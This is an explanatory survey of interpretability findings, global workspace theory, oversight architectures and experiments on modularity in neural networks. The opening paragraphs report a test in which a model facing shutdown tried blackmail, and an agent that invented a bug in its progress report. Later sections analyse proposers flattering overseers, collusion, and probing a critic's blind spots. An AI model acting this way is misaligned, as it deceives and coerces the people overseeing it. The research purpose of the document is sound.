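The lens can reveal influences on a model's decision that do not appear in its output. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude in a scenario where, as an email assistant, it learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. In 180 attempts, the model never tried to blackmail the executive. When the researchers removed the vectors for these and related words, it tried 13 times. Its suspicion that the situation was a test contributed to its good behaviour, although it still did not attempt blackmail in most cases after the vectors were removed.

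In another experiment, the researchers tried to change the J-space by training Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if someone interrupted it. They took unfinished tasks, added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained the model only on a thoughtful reply. Later they gave it 27 tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 J-lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model. On a second honesty test, removing such vectors reversed only part of the improvement.

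This supports the idea that the model acts partly on representations of things it could say. But some of its plans might not be visible. A well-practised form of bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, as the handling of line breaks does, and the basic lens can directly identify only concepts that have a single-token word.

### How close it comes to the theory

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found everything that global workspace theory describes. The theory starts with specialised, encapsulated processors, but the researchers found no clearly separable ones that feed into the J-space. Domain-specific circuits, like those Han and colleagues identified, might be such processors, though the J-space experiments don't show that these circuits communicate through it.

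Broadcasting also works differently in a transformer than in the brain, where activity can circulate through loops and sustain a thought. In a transformer, information passes through each layer once for every token, so a layer can send content only to later layers. Attention can carry that content to later tokens, and the model can write words and read them back, but it has no equivalent of the brain's continuous activity.

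It is also uncertain whether concepts compete for entry as the theory requires. Gurnee and colleagues investigated this by replacing a country's name in a sentence with a weighted mixture of two countries and gradually changing the weights. In the early layers, the activity also changed gradually, but from around the start of the workspace layers, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This looks like ignition, but it doesn't explain how the model selects content for the J-space, and the researchers say they have not identified the mechanism.

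Dehaene and Naccache call the work a landmark, but originally objected that it didn't demonstrate ignition. They see the new experiment as a sign of limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble those in people. They also asked for tests based on experiments with humans. In one test that followed, the model read a passage that hinted at a country, such as France, and had to either name the country or avoid naming it. Removing the country's vector from the earlier workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to use the name when it was supposed to avoid it. So the model can use the same concept in different ways at different depths.

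Butlin and colleagues distinguish three increasingly bold claims. The first is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning while most aren't, and they consider the evidence for this strong. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but aren't convinced, because representations useful for arithmetic might become available in quite a different way from those useful for creative writing. The third is that the stream also connects a set of specialised modules, as the theory describes. The experiments support the first claim much better than the other two.

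Outsiders can't inspect the weights of the Claude models used in the original experiments. But another commentator, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. Anthropic has also released its code and a demonstration on such open-weight models.

### A shared format

The J-space behaves like a module in that it has a distinguishable job and suppressing it damages some abilities much more than others. But its vectors are directions in the same residual stream that carries everything else, and it has no neurons of its own. Dehaene and Naccache contrast this with the brain, where they expect the workspace to rely on specialised neurons with long connections. The J-space is therefore better thought of as a shared format than as a separate region. Many later computations can use a result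 in this format, whichever part of the network produced it.

Training determines what uses the directions in the J-space, and researchers can only add or remove directions afterward. In a language agent's harness, by contrast, a programmer assigns the read and write permissions for the memories.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the format is based on words because a language model acts by producing words. They expect that, if so, models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. A household robot trained to output movements might share plans for its arm through the workspace in a form with no verbal equivalent, and a lens that detects only words would miss them.

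## Proposers, critics and checkers: dividing an agent so that it can be overseen

Nobody designed the J-space, so researchers had to find it before they could read it. In other proposals, designers plan for oversight from the start by dividing the agent so that some parts judge or limit the others and plans pass between parts in a form people can read.

### Minsky's critics and censors

Marvin Minsky gave an early account of such parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes a mind as many simple agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder does little more than switch on other agents, such as one that finds a block and one that puts it on top. This picture is based partly on the brain. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes the brain's functions as the work of thousands of specialised subsystems.

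Minsky (1994), in *Negative Expertise*, argued that much of what experts know is what not to do. A person leaving a room doesn't even consider jumping out of the window. Minsky attributed this to parts he called critics, each of which learns to recognise one kind of mistake. His draft chapter *From Pain to Suffering* sorts critics by how early they act, using the example of a hand and a flame:

- A corrector gives a warning once the hand is already moving towards the flame, which may be too late.
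- A suppressor vetoes the movement while the person is still considering it.
- A censor acts earlier still, so the idea of touching the flame never comes up.

In the household robot, a corrector might stop the arm as it lowers a plastic jug onto the hob. A suppressor would reject the plan to heat the jug, and a censor would keep the jug off the list of options.

Censors save the most time, because they don't interrupt anything. But a censor that steers away from trouble several steps ahead has to remember the steps that lead there. *Censors*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, points out that the memory needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, there are a thousand possible sequences of three steps and a million of six. Censors are also the hardest critics to oversee, because the plans they prevent never arise and so can't be logged, as a plan vetoed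 by a suppressor can.

Minsky also imagined a mind with two parts, an A-brain that deals with the outside world and a B-brain that can observe and influence only the A-brain. If the A-brain repeats itself or gets lost in details, the B-brain makes it try something else. It can do this without understanding what the A-brain is working on. A B-brain with no concept of a kettle could stop the robot from repeatedly pressing the broken kettle's switch, but it couldn't tell that a new plan would burn someone. Laird and colleagues considered this kind of separate monitor unnecessary.

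Minsky preferred to add a critic rather than alter the skill that went wrong, because other skills may depend on the same connections. But critics accumulate. Some experts, he wrote, know so many ways for a project to fail that they find it hard to explore new ideas. He suggested that people switch most of their critics off to think of possibilities, then switch many of them back on to examine the results.

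### Drexler's services and open agencies

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, assigns these two stages to separate systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to picturing advanced AI as a single agent with a goal of its own. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or testing a design. No single system has to be general. If no existing service can do a job, other services develop a new one, so a service never has to rewrite itself.

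Drexler limits a system's tasks more than its knowledge. A system needs to know a lot of chemistry to translate chemistry textbooks well, but its task still ends when it has translated the last page.

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) adapted the idea to generative models such as language models. Some systems propose plans and others criticise them. People make the important choices, and further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines. The goal is given as a prompt, and the proposers discard most of what they produce. The model describes functional roles, and Drexler stresses that a large, highly capable system could fill any or all of them.

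The agent's parts communicate mainly through the written plan. The systems that carry it out have to be able to interpret it, so it can't exist only as activity inside the proposer's network. Critics can also reject a plan just because it is poorly explained.

Drexler thinks a single agent may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks such as driving or playing board games. Making tea is probably another such task, since a panel of proposers and critics could take longer to discuss it than a single agent would take to do it. He recommends open agencies for large projects that need many skills over a long time, such as building a factory.

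### Planning a library

Suppose a town wants a new library. Drexler's 2019 description of a design system and his later model together suggest the following process:

1. Councillors describe what they want in ordinary language. An interface system turns this into a formal specification, for instance at least 200 seats, a cost of at most £12 million, and a ground floor above flood level.
2. Several proposers produce many designs, some of them based on a shared collection of earlier ones.
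3. Critics simulate and score the designs. One calculates loads, one estimates costs, and another predicts what residents would object to. Most designs go no further.
4. The councillors choose one of the remaining designs.
5. Separate systems order materials, schedule the work and run the machines. None of them can change the design.
6. Monitors compare the work with the plan. If the ground turns out to be softer than expected, work stops and the proposers revise the design.

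Unlike LeCun's cost module, the critics don't have to combine everything into a single number. Suppose four designs pass the safety checks:

| Design | Cost | Seats | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 million | 200 | 24 months |
| B | £12 million | 260 | 24 months |
| C | £12 million | 200 | 15 months |
| D | £11 million | 200 | 26 months |

The critics can drop D, because A has as many seats and is cheaper and faster to build. Choosing between A, B and C depends on what a seat or a month is worth, which the councillors still decide.

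### Manipulation and collusion

The councillors' choice is worth little if the proposers manipulate it. Suppose training rewards a proposer for good results from its plans. Its expected reward is p × V, where p is the probability that the councillors accept a plan and V is the plan's value if they do. For a plan with a value of 10, an honest description that the councillors would accept half the time gives an expected reward of 5, while a flattering description that they would accept nine times out of ten gives 9.

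Drexler's remedy is to optimise only V, the value of the plan if the councillors accept it. Both descriptions then score 10, so flattery does not raise the score. He acknowledges that competition for customers may still favour systems whose advice is appealing but harmful. Somebody also has to estimate V for plans that nobody carries out.

Proposers and critics might also collude to deceive people. Drexler argues that designers can readily prevent this by using many systems with different training, information and objectives, so that any one critic could expose a deception. The systems should also keep no memory from one problem to the next, which makes it hard for them to trade favours.

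Developers can arrange these conditions, but they conflict with some of the ways people build language agents. Using one model in every role is cheaper, and an agent needs memory for a two-year project. In 2023 Drexler replied that developers can make models differ through training and prompting, and that communication and lasting memory are optional. His reply is more convincing for answering separate questions than for managing a building site.

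### Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI

Drexler's critics can be wrong, and his model includes no proof that a plan is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others, describes a family of approaches that would require a quantitative guarantee. They have three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
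- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

The guarantee may be an upper limit, ε, on the probability of breaking the specification:

P(violation | plan, world model) ≤ ε.

For a crane at the library, the specification might be that no load may pass over a person. The world model would have to cover the crane, the wind and the places where people walk, but not books. It should also be conservative where possible. If gusts at the site reach 15 metres per second, for example, the model might allow for 20.

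The verifier can use several world models when people are unsure which is right. Suppose the limit is 0.0001 if the ground is firm and 0.01 if it is soft. If nobody knows how likely each is, the verifier has to report the worse figure, 0.01. If the ground has a 90% chance of being firm, the combined limit is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109.

The proof covers only what is in the model. If the builders take a shortcut under the crane and the model leaves this out, somebody may get hurt even though the proof is valid.

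Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a different arrangement called Scientist AI. Its purpose is to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses the theories to answer questions. Both take account of uncertainty, so the system doesn't have to trust its favourite theory. In simplified form, the probability that an action causes harm is

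P(harm | action, data) = sum over all theories of P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

The system could serve as a guardrail for a separate AI agent by estimating this probability for each action the agent proposed. Software would block the action if the estimate was too high. The system would calculate the same kind of average as in the example of firm and soft ground, but with learned estimates instead of proven limits.

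Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI both separate knowledge of the world from the power to act, whereas the actor in LeCun's design uses the world model directly to find better actions. People could inspect the specification in a Guaranteed Safe AI system, but they would first have to write it in a form the verifier can use. Scientist AI could estimate the answer to a question that is hard to formalise, such as whether a message would mislead its reader, but it couldn't prove that the estimate was right.

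An adviser with no goals can still do harm because, as Drexler points out, it affects the world through the people who follow its advice. If somebody asks which actions would make the most money and then carries them all out, the adviser and the person together act like an agent.

### What has been built

Parts of Drexler's scheme are in use. MAP, for example, separates proposing from checking, although a single model does both and no person chooses between plans. Drexler's 2023 review of his report, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, says that the general picture fits reality quite well. But he had expected specialised systems to provide the services, and one technology, language models, can provide many of them.

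Dalrymple led the largest attempt to build something like Guaranteed Safe AI, the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Writing as davidad, he described it in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* as a kind of open agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that people can verify.

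The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that the agency would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its mathematical tools instead. It cancelled its plan to fund a general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA now concentrates on the tools and their use in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. The tools might eventually form part of a gatekeeper, but the programme no longer aims to build the whole system.

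*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn to predict its surroundings while building a simpler symbolic model that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work that measured how far such a model departs from the original, and other work that guaranteed safe improvements in an agent's behaviour. But it presents the combination as a vision and does not include a working general system.

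Scientist AI is also at an early stage. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop the system.

### Safe parts in an unsafe whole

Services that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Suppose the town keeps using whichever cost estimator leads to the most approved projects, and whichever design service wins the most work. After a few years, the surviving services may tend to produce low estimates and large buildings, although no developer gave any of them that goal. A reader of Drexler's essay similarly objected that the parts of an open agency would face great pressure to obtain larger budgets.

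Drexler expects services that bring in resources or avoid being scrapped to spread, as they do in an economy. He doesn't equate this tendency with an agent that has a will, but he writes that linked services could develop risky, agent-like behaviour and that preventing this needs further study.

Another reader replied that every deception leaves a record, so people would stop using a system once they caught it deceiving them. That works for individual lies, but the estimators in this example may never lie. Each could give a defensible figure while the selection among them pushed the figures down. To detect this, monitors would have to track the results of the whole process over several years, for instance by comparing estimates with final costs. Guaranteed Safe AI similarly requires the world model to include all effects relevant to the specification, including those that come from the parts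 acting together.

### Whether single agents would win

A divided agent may also be less capable than a unified one. In a comment reproduced in *Open Thread 208* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that, unlike Drexler, he expects general AI to be unified and non-modular. One reason for this view is that mixing the parts can be efficient. If an agent has the goal of reaching a library with step-free access, its world model can sort buildings by their entrances and ignore the colour of their bricks. A world model that has to serve every possible goal can't leave out such details.

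In 2019 Drexler replied that a single agent would need all the same abilities, and that combining them in one system only hides the complexity. By 2023 he accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened this argument, because one network had acquired so many abilities. His other reply is still strong for projects like the library. The design is meant to give people what they want, so asking them is part of the work.

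Speed is a more serious difficulty, because people can't approve every movement of a crane. Drexler would let automatic systems react quickly within a plan that people had chosen slowly, and he notes that governments already prepare for emergencies this way. This works when somebody has foreseen the kind of emergency. A company whose rivals let AI make larger decisions may also be tempted to do the same.

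Checks cost money too. A reader who defended the open agency model guessed that it would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware when running. Rodionov's verification agent used much less, up to about three times the computation of the simplest agent. Neither figure measures the cost of overseeing a large project, but a company that could lose a building through one mistake has good reason to pay for some checking.

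### Shared errors

A proposer and a critic can make the same mistake without colluding. For example, the language model might propose putting a plastic jug on the hob and then approve its own proposal. In the library example, both the proposer and the critic might wrongly believe that a certain type of clay is firm.

Suppose each of three critics misses a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If instead half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss it in about 5% of cases, 50 times as often. Adding more critics with the same blind spot would hardly help.

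Models from different developers may share fewer blind spots, but they too can learn from much of the same text. The best remedy is a different kind of check, such as a test bore in the clay or a structural calculation by ordinary software.

A proposer can also find a critic's errors by trying repeatedly. If a critic wrongly passes 1% of dangerous designs, a proposer that submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the critic's errors are independent. Explaining each rejection, as MAP's Monitor does, helps an honest proposer correct its mistakes, but it could also help a dishonest one learn what the critic overlooks.

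### Would a good enough checker make the rest unnecessary?

Some sceptics think that adding a safety module cannot make a finished agent safe. They argue that the module would have to understand every plan and all its consequences, and would then be so capable that designers could put it in charge and discard the rest of the agent.

This doesn't follow when checking is easier than producing. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a moment, but finding the two factors from 8,051 alone takes longer, and for numbers with hundreds of digits the difference is enormous. A short program can also check each line of a mathematical proof that it could never have discovered.

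Designers could in principle turn any checker into a planner by giving it every possible plan until one passed, but there can be too many plans to try. A building with only 300 yes-or-no design choices has 2³⁰⁰ possible designs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the checker tests only for safety, the search might be short but useless, since an empty building site would probably pass. Minsky made the same point about censors, that knowing what might go wrong isn't enough to solve a complex problem.

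The sceptics have a better case when checking requires the same predictions as planning. To judge whether a new insulating material will make people ill in twenty years, a checker needs to know at least as much about the material as the proposer. Otherwise, the proposer may produce a plan whose danger the checker can't recognise.

Even then, the checker could reject everything it doesn't understand, or require the proposer to supply a proof it can follow. The town would lose some good designs, but the checker could remain simpler than the proposer. Guaranteed Safe AI can use this method because checking a proof may take much less ability than finding one. The hard part is then getting the world model and the specification right, since checking a proof doesn't show whether either describes the real world correctly.

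A checker that was as capable as the proposer might still be worth keeping separate, to avoid the lenient self-grading that Byrnes warned about.

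## When parts form and stay separate: controlled experiments

A company can keep a proposer and a checker separate by running them as separate programs. Parts are harder to keep separate when they are networks that learn together, because training can undo the division the designer intended.

### How joint training mixes roles

Suppose developers train three networks together for the household robot: a planner, a world model, and a critic that predicts how pleased people will be. The backward calculation that lets LeCun's actor improve a plan then also uses the critic's output to adjust the planner's weights. After enough training, the planner mostly proposes the kinds of plan that score well, such as ones that end with hot tea, so part of the goal is now in the planner. If the developers install a new critic that rewards saving electricity, the planner may keep proposing hot drinks until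 they retrain it.

The world model can absorb preferences through its categories, as with the agent that sorted buildings by their entrances. The robot's world model might group a sponge with a paper bag because neither can hold boiling water, but that grouping would not help the robot wipe a table.

The system will probably still be roughly modular, but the boundaries between its parts will be blurred. A developer who inspected only the critic would miss the goals stored elsewhere.

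### Why cooperating parts need a stable format

There is also reason to expect clear boundaries, because parts that cooperate need a consistent data format, or internal interface. Suppose a vision network has to indicate to an arm network which cup to pick up. The arm network can respond correctly only if the same pattern of numbers always means the same cup. If the vision network's patterns drifted, the arm would pick up the wrong cups, and the resulting errors would push the two networks back towards agreement.

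The format would probably have parts of its own. If cups come in ten colours, ten sizes and ten positions, a format with a code for every possible cup would need 1,000 codes, but one with separate codes for colour, size and position would need only 30. It would also be easier for a third network that needed information about cups to learn the existing format than to establish a new one. Researchers who decoded such a format could read everything sent in it. The J-space fits this description fairly well, since replacing one country with another in it often changed the answers to several questions.

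One objection is that large programs can work without clear internal boundaries. The database program MySQL contains a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in almost every search. Programmers have optimised it for about 20 years, often by reusing whichever variable was available. The rest of the program still calls the function by name and gives it a fixed set of inputs, so this is only a partial counterexample. But it suggests that optimisation doesn't necessarily make the inside of a working part more orderly.

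The argument from interfaces also assumes that specialised parts already exist. Experiments on small networks, where researchers can change one condition at a time, help show when training or evolution produces such parts.

### Interference between two tasks

Whether two tasks should share a weight depends on whether they need the same value. Suppose a weight w sets how firmly the robot grips, and a full kettle needs a grip of 5 while an egg needs 1. The error is (w − 5)² for the kettle and (w − 1)² for the egg.

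Training on the kettle alone brings the grip, w, to 5. The robot then practises with an egg. The slope of the egg's error is 2 × (5 − 1) = 8, so with a learning rate of 0.25, one step lowers w by 2, to 3. The egg's error falls from 16 to 4, but the kettle's rises from 0 to 4. With more practice on eggs, w approaches 1 and the robot drops the kettle. Training on both objects at once doesn't solve the problem, because the best compromise, w = 3, leaves an error of 4 for each.

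This is interference. Two separate weights would remove it if the network could identify which object it was holding and use the right weight. Practice with eggs would then not change the weight used for the kettle. But sharing a weight is better when two jobs need the same value. If the second object were a full saucepan that also needed a grip of 5, practice with either object would improve both skills.

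### Whether networks reuse their parts

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested whether ordinary training produces this kind of division. They trained a network, froze its weights, and trained a mask that kept or removed each weight. The mask's training rewarded performance on one chosen job and penalised every weight kept. The remaining weights were roughly the part of the network that did the job.

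In one experiment, a network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers and output only the last two digits of each result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the layers between them, so the network had partly separated the two operations. Csordás and colleagues doubted that the separation was enough to prevent interference.

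In another experiment, networks had to add two pairs of numbers, and each pair had its own inputs and outputs. The networks learned addition separately for each pair, although one adder could have served both. When the researchers removed all the weights needed for the first pair, a simple feedforward network still added the second pair correctly 94% of the time, and a recurrent network 100% of the time. Their accuracy on the first pair fell to 20% and 2%, respectively.

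Csordás and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is routing. To reuse an adder, a network must deliver the second pair of numbers to it in the same format as the first, then send the answer somewhere else. In an ordinary network, the same weights both move and transform information, so the two pairs tend to arrive in different formats. This weakens the argument from interfaces, because parts may duplicate each other's work instead of using a common format.

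The researchers found something similar in networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. Even after training on every kind of combination, the networks had weights that they needed only for particular combinations, although the same rules governed every combination. One of these networks was a transformer, but it was small, and today's language models learn from far more varied text.

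### Whether training finds the right specialisation

A designer can try to help by supplying separate modules and a mechanism that chooses between them. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small models to find out how much this helps. Their artificial tasks contained between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest version, the correct answer was

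y = α[c]x[1] + β[c]x[2],

where x[1] and x[2] are two random inputs and c indicates which rule applies. Each rule has its own α and β, so an ideal system would use a different module for each rule.

They compared four designs:

- The monolithic model was a single network that received the inputs and the rule number.
- The modular model had as many modules as there were rules, and learned from all the information how much each module should contribute.
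- A second modular model could use only the rule number to decide between modules, so the other inputs couldn't distract it.
- In the fourth model, the researchers assigned one module to each rule in advance.

The model with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. The ordinary modular model usually beat the monolithic one, but often by only a small margin. With few rules, the monolithic model was often as good or better.

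Training often led to collapse, in which the system neglected some modules and used others for several rules. (This is different from the collapse of a JEPA's representations.) Mittal and colleagues measured the worst case as 1 − R × p, where R is the number of modules and p is the share of the work done by the least used one. With four modules, this is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0 if each does a quarter of the work, and 1 if one of them does nothing.

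Collapse and poor specialisation both worsened as the number of rules increased. Letting the system choose a module by rule number alone helped only a little. These models could therefore have used the ideal division and performed better, but end-to-end training didn't find it. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each model, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. They suggest adding further pressures, such as load balancing. Labels can also help, like those that gave MiCRo's experts their subjects at the start of training.

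### Whether separate wiring produces separate jobs

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested whether limiting the connections between modules would make them specialise. The network had two modules of 25 neurons, and each received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to identify one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even, or one of each. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

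The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that actually existed. For this network, the usual measure of structural modularity is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is 0 when every possible connection between the two modules exists and approaches 0.5 as those connections are removed. At p = 0.1, with about 62 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, Q is already 0.41. Many researchers would call such a network very modular, but its modules specialised only weakly, and each also held information about the other's digit. Specialisation rose sharply only when almost no connections between the modules were left.

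Scarcity within the modules also mattered. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both. The modules also specialised less when the two digits were often the same, because either digit could then be used to predict the other.

Specialisation also changed during a task. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange information. When the pictures were noisy, it kept falling, because each new exchange helped the modules interpret the pictures. A part can therefore have a distinct job when a task begins and a less distinct one a few steps later, and a single ablation score would not show this change.

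The experiment used very small networks and only one kind of task, but it shows that a designer can't assume sparse wiring will separate the jobs. Rossigneux and Haroun, who cite the experiment, study competition between modules during training as another possible pressure.

### Goals that change but share their parts

In 2005, the biologists Kashtan and Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals keep changing but the sub-problems within them stay the same. They simulated evolution by copying the most successful networks, with random changes, over many generations.

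One task in this research uses an artificial retina with eight pixels. In one environment, a network has to report whether there is an object on both the left and the right, and in another, whether there is an object on either side. Both goals require a detector for each side and differ only in how the two results are combined. A network with two separate detectors can switch goals with a few changes at the end, while a more tangled network may need changes throughout. Networks that adapt quickly have an advantage each time the environment switches.

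Kashtan and Alon describe the result as a move towards networks that are close to good solutions for all the goals. With a constant goal, evolution usually produced tangled networks that worked well but adapted slowly. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, which helped explain why changing goals can also speed up evolution.

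Whether networks become modular also depends on the kind of mutation. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that networks seldom became modular when mutations added random numbers to their connection strengths. Simulations often use this kind of mutation, but adding a random number hardly ever reduces a connection to exactly zero. It is also unclear how often real environments change in the way the theory requires.

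### A cost for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) showed in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* that modules can evolve under a fixed goal if connections are penalised. They used the same retina task and ran 50 simulations of 25,000 generations for each condition. In one condition, evolution selected networks only for accuracy. In the other, it also favoured shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time.

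| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to switch from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations needed to switch from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

The last two rows come from additional simulations that started with networks that already gave perfect answers. Networks evolved with the connection cost became more modular and adapted much faster. Clune and colleagues found perfect solutions among both modular and non-modular networks, so selection for accuracy did little to favor modular ones. The perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular because they left out unnecessary connections between the left and right detectors.

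Basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. Combining the cost with changing goals produced more modularity than either alone. But the cost also raised Q on a task that needed information from every pixel at once and had no natural sub-problems. Like Béna and Goodman's result, this is a reason not to infer that parts do separate jobs because they are wired separately.

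*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy, which further helped them adapt. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applied a connection cost to agents that learned from rewards in simple navigation tasks. As the cost increased, the networks developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. At still higher costs, they used only information about the goal, and past a certain point their performance collapsed, so a designer has to choose the cost carefully.

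Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, also obtained modular connections, using a training penalty based on noise that grows with the strength of a signal. They report that the penalty made networks more robust and better at handling new combinations of familiar elements.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out mathematically when networks that keep their activity low should use separate neurons for separate variables. They conclude that this depends on the range of values the variables take, not on whether the variables are statistically independent. The correlation between the digits Béna and Goodman used may therefore only partly explain their result.

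### Modules from a smooth gradient

Modules can also form without any selection for performance. In *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025) describe a mechanism they call peak selection. They applied it to grid cells, which are neurons that fire in a repeating triangular pattern as an animal moves. Grid cells form distinct modules that differ in the spacing of this pattern, although many properties of the underlying tissue change smoothly.

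A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a smooth change can produce sharp boundaries. Suppose local competition between cells allows only spacings of 30, 42 and 60 centimetres, while a smooth gradient along the tissue shifts the preferred spacing from 30 to 60. Each patch of cells settles on the allowed spacing closest to the preferred one. The actual spacing stays at 30 until the preferred spacing passes 36, then jumps to 42, and jumps again to 60 when the preferred spacing passes 51. This divides the tissue into three modules, one for each allowed spacing.

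MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* reports that the number of modules in the model stays the same when the system gets larger. The theory also predicts that there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly at the boundary between modules. It could explain how grid cell modules form, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. It is also further from the design of AI agents than the other experiments, because grid cell modules all do the same kind of job at different scales, while parts of an agent such as a planner and a critic do different jobs.

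### What is known about large models

None of these experiments used a network close to the size of a modern language model. The broadest evidence at that scale comes from the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found. They argue that separation doesn't require the energy limits of a brain, because the models' training error doesn't penalise the number of active neurons. This is a good argument that energy limits aren't necessary, but it is weaker evidence against the need for a penalty on connections, because developers often add a small penalty for large weights, which may have a similar effect.

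The variety of the training text may be another cause. The text moves between subjects that combine the same skills in different ways, much as Kashtan and Alon's goals did. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with and without that variety, but Han and colleagues studied finished models. They also cite a smaller image network that developed separate parts for faces and objects after learning to recognise both, so varied tasks can at least accompany specialisation in other networks.

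The closest thing to a controlled test in language models is the much smaller MiCRo, whose experts specialised more reliably when each had its own attention part. This supports Mittal and colleagues' conclusion that separate modules often need extra help to specialise, but the result doesn't show whether large models reuse their parts. Researchers could test this by giving a large model the same operation in two contexts, removing the weights it needs in one, and checking whether it also loses the ability in the other.
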